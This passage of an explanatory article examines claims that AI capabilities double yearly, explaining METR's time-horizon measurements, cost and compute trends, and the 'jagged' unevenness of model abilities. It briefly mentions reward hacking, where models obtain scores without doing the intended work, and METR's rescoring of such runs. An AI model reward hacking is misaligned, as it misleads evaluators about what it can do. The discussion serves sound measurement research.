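# Are AI capabilities doubling every year? Measured growth and uneven ability

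## The doubling claim and the idea of uneven ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have improved quickly since 2022, and researchers, companies and journalists have tried to quantify the pace. They usually express it as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. These figures gave rise to a popular claim that AI capabilities double every year or faster. People also often call AI "jagged", meaning that it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. The same writers often use both descriptions, sometimes in the same article.

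Each of these systems is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, with few rules written by hand. A large language model (LLM), the kind discussed here, learns patterns from enormous quantities of text and code, and can then answer questions, write prose or write software. An agent is a model with tools and the ability to plan, so it can work alone for a while. For example, it might run a program, read the error message and try again. A frontier model is among the most capable at the time of its release. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

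### How people state the doubling claim

In the Sky News report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Manthorpe (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. Manthorpe explained that METR's chart tracks the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by the time a person would need. "Twice as good" therefore meant tasks twice as long at the same failure rate. Manthorpe remarked that a business would not last very long if it handed its operations to a system that failed that often.

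A looser figure had been circulating since April 2024, when Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in One Useful Thing's *What just happened, what is happening next* that the best estimates showed capabilities doubling every 5 to 14 months. Within days the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, that the study behind the figure contained nothing about capabilities improving. That study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated how fast the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed performance was falling. A reader who commented under Marcus's essay asked whether a doubling of capabilities would mean twice the score on some test, twice as much work in a given time, or half the power for the same task.

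### The arithmetic of doubling times

If a quantity Q doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown to

Q(t) = Q(0) × 2^(t/d).

Setting t to 12 gives the annual factor, the number of times larger that the quantity becomes in a year:

annual factor = 2^(12/d).

The annual growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into a year. A doubling time of 12 months gives 2^1, or 2 times a year. A doubling time of 7 months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's largely software tasks, which gives 2^(12/3.6), or about 10 times a year.

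Because growth compounds, different doubling times soon lead to very different totals. Over two years, doubling times of 12, 7 and 3.6 months give growth of 4, 11 and about 100 times. Even Mollick's range of 5 to 14 months implies annual growth of anywhere from 5.3 times down to 1.8 times, which is slower than doubling every year. After three years, growth would be nearly 150 times at the fast end and about 6 times at the slow end.

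Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of a each year has a doubling time of 12 / log2(a) months. If a quantity such as a price falls by a factor of a each year, the same expression gives its halving time. A lag between models can also be converted into a ratio of task lengths. In One Useful Thing in 2026, Mollick estimated that the best Chinese models, which anyone may download, were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American models. If both groups' task lengths doubled every seven months, the American models would at any given date handle tasks 1.8 to 3.3 times as long.

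Charts of this kind of growth usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen. Steady doubling makes a straight line on such an axis and faster doubling makes a steeper one, so a change of pace is easy to see. On an ordinary axis, the same data stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply. A British technology entrepreneur described the experience to Manthorpe as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything." According to Mollick, people feel steady doubling as a series of shocks because each change over a fixed period is larger than the one before. In his example, an organisation that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 was planning around systems that managed about two hours of work and made mistakes fairly often. Within months, after three doublings, one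 prompt could yield sixteen hours of work or more.

### What doubles, and how fast

People cite doubling times for other quantities besides task length, and the doubling time for task length itself depends on which tasks are used. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the tasks that models can complete within a narrow set of cybersecurity tasks. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI left open whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend.

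Computing power is an input to AI, so its growth doesn't directly measure what models can do. Two analyses from the research group Epoch AI report different growth rates because they measure different things. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, counted the total capacity of AI chips since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, counted the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter since 2024, which adds to that total. Emberson's figure happens to match the seven months in the Sky News report, so someone who hears only that "AI doubles every seven months" cannot tell whether the speaker means the length of a programming task or the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips.

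Estimates of growth vary most when they are based on cost. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to produce three estimates for 2025 to 2026, which can all be correct because they answer different questions. Prices fell by about 10% a year by the methods that statistical agencies apply to software, and roughly halved each year when adjusted for the quality of the models on sale. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which produce long written working before they answer, increased the use of tokens (the fragments of text by which companies bill)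 faster than the price of a token fell.

The table gives the main rates as annual factors so they can be compared. For quantities that shrink, the factor is how many times smaller they become each year.

| Quantity | Source | Doubling or halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks, as reported in February 2026 | Manthorpe, from METR | 7 months | 3.3 |
| Length of largely software tasks, November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 10 |
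| Length of cybersecurity tasks, estimate of February 2026 | AISI | 4.7 months | 5.9 |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | Emberson | 7 months | 3.3 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Josh You | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Training computation for a fixed performance (shrinking) | Ho and colleagues | about 8 months | 2.8 |
| Cost of a fixed performance on five benchmarks (shrinking) | Roodman | 3.2 months | 13 |
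| Quality-adjusted price of AI services (shrinking) | Zhu | 11 months | 2.1 |

Benchmark scores do not fit into such a table, since a percentage cannot keep doubling. Marcus used the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, on which no model can go from 85% to 115%. He suspected that the practical ceiling might be nearer 95%, because benchmarks contain flaws and a perfect score could mean that a model had memorised the answers. Once models cluster near the top, the benchmark can no longer distinguish them, which researchers call saturation, so flat scores near a ceiling are weak evidence about progress. Marcus knew of this problem but still took the flattening of MMLU scores in early 2024 as a sign of diminishing returns, together with a similar pattern on a word puzzle where scores were far from the ceiling. The growth that METR and AISI have measured since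 then counts against his conclusion.

A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x0))), where x is the model's ability, x0 is the ability at which it succeeds half the time, and k is the steepness of the curve. The curve is easier to understand in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 32 and double with every new model. The scores then run 3%, 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%. The score nearly doubles each time at the start and rises slowly by the end, although the odds double at every step. The same steady improvement in odds therefore looks like exponential growth in the first four scores and a plateau in the last three.

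To avoid the ceiling, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Whether 174 points represent twice as much capability as 87 depends on the type of scale.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is defined as the unevenness of a model's abilities across tasks, compared with the usual pattern in people. People expect a system that converses fluently and solves hard problems to have many other abilities, since a person who could do those things would. Nobody expects a pocket calculator to do an accountant's job just because it multiplies well, even though its abilities are far more uneven than any language model's.

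The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox, as this became known, contrasts reasoning with sensing and moving. The present term also covers gaps among tasks that a model performs entirely in text.

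The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper on a field experiment with knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and seven other researchers. They suggested that AI creates a "jagged technological frontier", where it does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about equally difficult. "Frontier" here means the boundary of what AI can do, not the most advanced models, as in "frontier model". On July 25, 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reported that Mollick replied within three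 minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. O'Toole concluded that the paper had probably inspired the phrase.

Karpathy contrasted this unevenness with human ability, writing in 2024 that a person's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quoted that remark and gave a more recent example of uneven ability in AI. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They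 advised him to walk, even though the car needed to be at the shop. Metz added that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026.

Reinforcement learning comes up repeatedly in accounts of this unevenness. In this training method, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method needs a signal of success, which can be generated automatically when a task is verifiable, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running a program's tests. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a philosophy essay or choosing a research direction, people have to judge the result, so the signal is slower and less certain. Metz reported that companies have had success with reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, but less in creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences.

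### Why the two claims bear on each other

Because AI abilities are jagged, the growth rate METR measured on software tasks cannot be assumed to hold for other abilities. It would be a rough guide to them if AI abilities rose and fell together, as Karpathy described them doing in people. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that coding "is not representative of everything AI does" because it is much easier to find out what is working in coding.

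Abilities can differ in level and still grow at the same pace, so unevenness alone does not rule out a common doubling rate. For example, a model might handle eight-hour tasks in programming and one-hour tasks in another field. If both lengths double every seven months, a single rate describes both, and the weaker field trails by three doublings, or 21 months. If programming instead doubles every 4 months and the other field every 24, then after two years the programming tasks are 64 times as long and the others twice as long, and the gap has widened from 8-fold to 256-fold. The claim "AI doubles every four months" would then be accurate for programming but far too high for the other field, and an average of the two rates would be wrong for both.

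Telling these cases apart requires a growth rate for each kind of task, and such rates exist mainly where success is easy to check. The recent doubling times for METR's software tasks and AISI's cybersecurity tasks are fairly similar, but the two fields are closely related. METR's update of November 2026 also included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by models to be useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those results show that models were less capable at such work in late 2026, but not that they were improving more slowly, and Kinniment and colleagues reported that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. To compare that improvement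 with the pace in software, researchers would need to repeat such tests over several generations of models, using a finer measure than whether a member of staff found the result useful.

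## How time horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

METR has measured the time horizons of AI models on software tasks, covering models released since 2019, starting with OpenAI's GPT-2. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models that are years apart. Working time has no ceiling at 100%, and the same unit applies to tasks that take two seconds or two days.

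### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite held 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 come from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) and are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names or completing one word of code. METR wrote them to measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take between one minute and 30 hours. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine, and writing a script that converts data between two formats, using only examples to work out the rules, takes just under an hour. The remaining seven tasks are the machine-learning research problems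 of RE-Bench, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. In one, part of a language model has been scrambled and the participant has to recover as much of its performance as possible.

Each task comes with code that scores the result, so nobody has to judge it. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and a newcomer can start work from them without knowing a project's history. Similar tasks form families, such as crosswords of different sizes.

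To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them. They had about five years of experience on average and worked in the same computer environment as the models. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 HCAST tasks themselves. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each timing, which is too large an error for a task that takes two seconds.

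A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose it because human times differ by multiples, so a few very slow attempts would pull up an ordinary average, and because it predicted the models' results better. They left out failed attempts, since many contractors had given up early to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Leaving out failures tends to make the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish a hard task are often the fast ones.

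Human participants in RE-Bench instead had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so every task counts as eight hours long. A model succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

### From test runs to a horizon

METR tests each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then run several independent attempts at every task in the main suite. Kwa and colleagues made about eight attempts per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for current results, reports that it later made six, or about a thousand runs per model. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the intended work, and rescore any runs where they find it. METR counts each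 attempt as a success or a failure, using a human-level threshold for tasks that allow partial scores.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that also describes benchmark scores. The chance p that the model completes a task of human time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The fit determines two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same equation has a simpler form in odds:

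p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and much shorter when β is small, because success then declines slowly as tasks get longer.

The fitting procedure looks for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. As METR (2026) set out in a note on its modelling assumptions, this means maximising the sum, over all tasks, of

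w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)),

where S is the share of attempts at which the model succeeded and w is a weight equal to one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task, where equal weights would make it count 16 times as much.

The method depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for models. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time is a weak predictor of difficulty for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, fits the same kind of curve but estimates the difficulty of each question from the test-takers'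 answers. METR bases difficulty on human timings instead, so its results are in minutes and hours.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong. With both horizons in minutes, the equation for the 80% horizon becomes

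25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β).

Taking logarithms gives 1/β = ln(137/25) / ln 4, which is about 1.23, so β is about 0.815. Together, h and β determine the whole curve, which predicts that GPT-5 succeeds in 94% of attempts at five-minute tasks, 66% at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks.

By the odds formula, a later model with twice GPT-5's horizon and the same slope would have 2^0.815, or about 1.76, times GPT-5's odds of success on every task. On a task of 2 hours 17 minutes, its success rate would be 64%, compared with 50% for GPT-5. A doubled horizon therefore means a moderate gain in reliability on any particular task and a large increase in the length of task the model completes half the time.

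Calculating a 99% horizon for GPT-5 gives about half a minute, but METR does not publish such values. Measuring them well would require many more very short tasks, and even then a few broken tasks could completely change the result. The half-minute figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and a few odd failures.

### What a horizon does not measure

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person takes to do the task, not the time the model takes. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have fewer things to look up. Stringing short tasks together does not lengthen a horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like finding the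 faults in a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

The 50% in the name is an average over tasks and attempts. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So 50% is not a reliable estimate of its chance of success on a particular two-hour job, because it would almost always succeed or almost always fail at most such jobs. Running the model again helps only with the tasks where its results vary. If a user could recognise the successful attempts, repeated tries would raise the share of completed tasks from about half towards two thirds.

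The human times also come from people who are new to the work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real repair jobs from METR's own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. One job took the maintainer 5 minutes and the contractor 81. Across the jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds roughly to a day's work by a contractor who is new to the code. An experienced employee might finish the same work in a morning, or even in half an hour.

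A time horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job AI could take over. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology optimists who took METR's chart as evidence that machines with most human skills were close, and chief executives who changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart covers programming and AI research tasks that have clear instructions and are scored automatically. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored automatically. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

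When Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve to human attempts, METR's contractors had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. One might expect about eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered the result artificially low because contractors had a financial reason to guess or give up, but it still means that a model with a two-hour horizon cannot simply be equated with a person who works for two hours.

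### Seven months per doubling, 2019 to 2025

Kwa and colleagues first published the trend in March 2025 and later added OpenAI's o3, released that April. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds and o3 one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. To estimate the pace, they plotted the logarithm of the horizon of each frontier model against its release date and fitted a straight line:

ln h = a + b × date.

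The doubling time, ln 2 / b, came to 207 days, or a little under seven months. This is growth of about a third of a percent a day.

To see how much this depended on the particular tasks and runs, they randomly sampled task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts, and recalculated the doubling time. Repeating this 10,000 times gave a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon because a sample with tasks that suit AI raises all the models' horizons together, which moves the trend line up without making it much steeper.

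The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at practically the same rate, every 204 days. This follows from the formula if the slope β is about the same across models, since the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of h. Because the tasks that models complete four times in five have lengthened just as quickly, the trend is also relevant to people who have little use for a system that fails half the time.

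Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. The horizon again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They cautioned that the 70-day figure may be too low. The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and they seem to underestimate how long the easiest tasks take. This lowers the measured horizons of the weaker models, which makes growth look faster.

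METR also scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources or conditions that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. Few of METR's tasks are very messy, however, so this result covers only mild levels of messiness.

Part of the growth came from models repeating failed actions less often. The researchers read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, which came out a year later. In 12 of its failed runs, the GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for the GPT-4 model. The two sets of failures are not quite comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks.

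The time horizon of o3 was clearly above the long-run trend, and Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. They had little confidence in the separate 2024–2025 trend, which was based on only seven frontier models.

### A larger suite and a faster recent trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty in the best models' time horizons. The confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was just under 2 hours to 21 hours on the old suite and just under 3 hours to 12 hours on the new one.

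METR retested 14 models on the new suite. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones to calculate the doubling time since 2019. The result was 196 days, the same as on the old suite, which had a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days (129 to 211) on the old suite. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109 on the old suite, and METR gave no interval for either figure.

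The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the measured horizons of early models and raised those of later ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. METR concluded that the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the new trend therefore measured a slightly different quantity. The two suites also share most of their tasks, so their agreement on rapid growth is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

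The new suite soon became inadequate for measuring new models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. That figure includes a correction METR made in March 2026, when it removed a penalty from its fitting code that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. METR reported that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

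The result for Opus 4.6 also made a recent forecast look too low. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Opus 4.5 held the record in January 2026 at about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a best 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra had raised her own middle estimate to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached half her middle estimate, and she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. But Cotra, who works at METR, did not treat the 12-hour figure as exact. She gave a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and described the task suite as nearly saturated.

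Saturation makes time horizon estimates less reliable. Estimating the 50% point requires shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. None of METR's tasks took more than about 30 hours, and few came close. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its 50% point lies at or beyond the length of the longest tasks, and a few results can move the estimate by many hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

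### The November 2026 update

METR responded to this problem with a suite of new, harder tasks (TH2). Kinniment and colleagues published the update on November 20, 2026. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It gave the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, close to the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 found for models since 2023.

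METR again rated difficulty by how long tasks take people. For the new tasks, it had to rely on estimates as well as on baselining, its term for timing people as they do the tasks. A single attempt at a 30-hour task takes nearly four working days, and METR would need several successful attempts to get a stable average. Length is therefore hardest to establish for the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

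Horizons measured on the new suite are not directly comparable with those on the old chart. The new tasks may be harder for models than old tasks that take humans the same time. That would lower the measured horizons, just as the move to Time Horizon 1.1 cut one GPT-4 model's horizon by more than half. Errors in the estimated human times could have a similar effect. Growth rates are most reliable when all the models have attempted the same tasks.

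### The growth rates compared with yearly doubling

The table shows METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon as annual growth factors, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them. A factor of 2 means doubling every year.

| Models covered | Source | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4 (2.9 to 4.6) |
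| Since 2019 | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 (4.8 to 10.6) |
| Since 2024 | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 |
| Chart before the November 2026 update | Newsroom America | 4 months | 8 |

All of these annual growth factors are well above 2. Even a doubling time of 240 days, the slow end of the first interval, gives a factor of 2.9. "Doubling every year" therefore understates the growth METR has measured in the length of checkable software tasks.

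"Doubling every year" understates the growth by an amount that depends mostly on the period measured. In Time Horizon 1.1, moving the starting point from 2019 to 2024 raises the annual growth factor from 3.6 to 17. Part of that difference reflects real acceleration, since the later models lie above the trend line through the earlier ones. But a short period contains few frontier models, so one strong or weak release can change the slope of the line, and small differences in doubling time become large differences in annual growth. For example, shortening the doubling time from 131 to 89 days multiplies the annual factor by 2.5.

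Errors that affect all the horizons by the same proportion do much less harm, because they shift the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, but the annual growth factor would stay the same.

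## How reliable the time-horizon trend is

### Uncertain human times

Errors in the human task times change the estimated doubling time if they are proportionally larger for longer tasks, but not if they are the same proportion for every task. This is because short tasks determine the horizons of early models, while long tasks determine those of recent ones. The long tasks also have the least reliable times, since METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest.

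METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated the size of the errors in task lengths by comparing several people's times on the same task, and staff estimates with times that people later recorded. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task with an estimated length of 16 hours could plausibly take a person anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, just as top exam scorers are disproportionately people who had a lucky day, so a model that solves those tasks gets too long a horizon.

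To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the human times, recalculated the horizons, and extrapolated backwards to estimate them with no error. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the horizons of models older than Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. When it capped every task at eight hours instead, recent horizons fell by 10–15%.

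The correction mostly affects the newest models, so it makes the trend slightly less steep. At 131 days per doubling, horizons double 8.4 times in three years. Cutting the last horizon by 36% removes about 0.6 of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 142 days. Annual growth falls from 6.9-fold to 6-fold.

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, including uncertainty from guessed times, small numbers of attempts and failed attempts. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the length of a task that some people never finish. Doubling times still hardly changed. Stronger participants may have done the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and METR's growth figure too low. This possible bias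 remains untested because METR has not published the necessary data.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR holds models to a fixed success rate even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. It instead defines the horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate equals the human rate. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

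The geometry of the two curves explains why the rates differ so much. If the model has horizon h and slope β, and people have horizon H and slope B, the curves cross at the length t where

β ln(h/t) = B ln(H/t).

Solving for t shows that each doubling of h produces β/(β − B) doublings of t. If the human slope B is 72% of the model slope β, that is about 3.6 doublings, matching the ratio between the two published rates. The 1.9-month figure is fragile because the two curves are nearly parallel, so a small shift in either one greatly changes where they cross. The figure also depends on how often people failed, and many of METR's contractors gave up early to look for better-paid tasks.

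### Few tasks, some of them public

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, one that can often shift a single horizon by a factor of two in either direction. According to shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range covered by only 14 tasks in the original suite. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A commenter replied that the growth rate is also based on data from the previous six years and supported by similar trends in other datasets. The suite is small because good tasks are expensive to make. In a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), METR's Thomas Kwa said the team made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable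 error bars.

Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin (2026) identified 35 of the task families from HCAST, which supplied most of the original suite's tasks longer than a minute. Eleven of these families contained tasks with public solutions, and the tasks themselves were public in another ten.

METR tested for this by leaving out the 34 of its 228 tasks whose instructions and solutions were both public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench, all of which are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed. On three others, its success rate was between 86% and 100%, up from 25% or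 50% for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does unusually well on other problems that involve optimising a program or a training run, so its RE-Bench scores are probably genuine. But a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the longest horizon METR had measured at the time.

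### The shape of the success curve

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They started from a version of METR's formula in which all the models share one slope:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2 t.

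Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α is the model's ability. They then replaced log2 t with f(log2 t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They required only that f never fall as tasks get longer. This let them estimate from the data how quickly difficulty rises at each task length.

In a further version, based on item response theory, Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty:

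difficulty = f(log2 t) + effect of the task's family + the task's own deviation.

Two tasks that both take a person an hour can therefore differ in difficulty for AI. This version also accounts for how little information repeated attempts at a task add. If attempts were independent, METR's formula would predict that all of a model's attempts at a task have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they actually did 83% of the time.

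To compare the versions, they split the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Both spline versions predicted better than the straight-line formula on all 12 accuracy measures.

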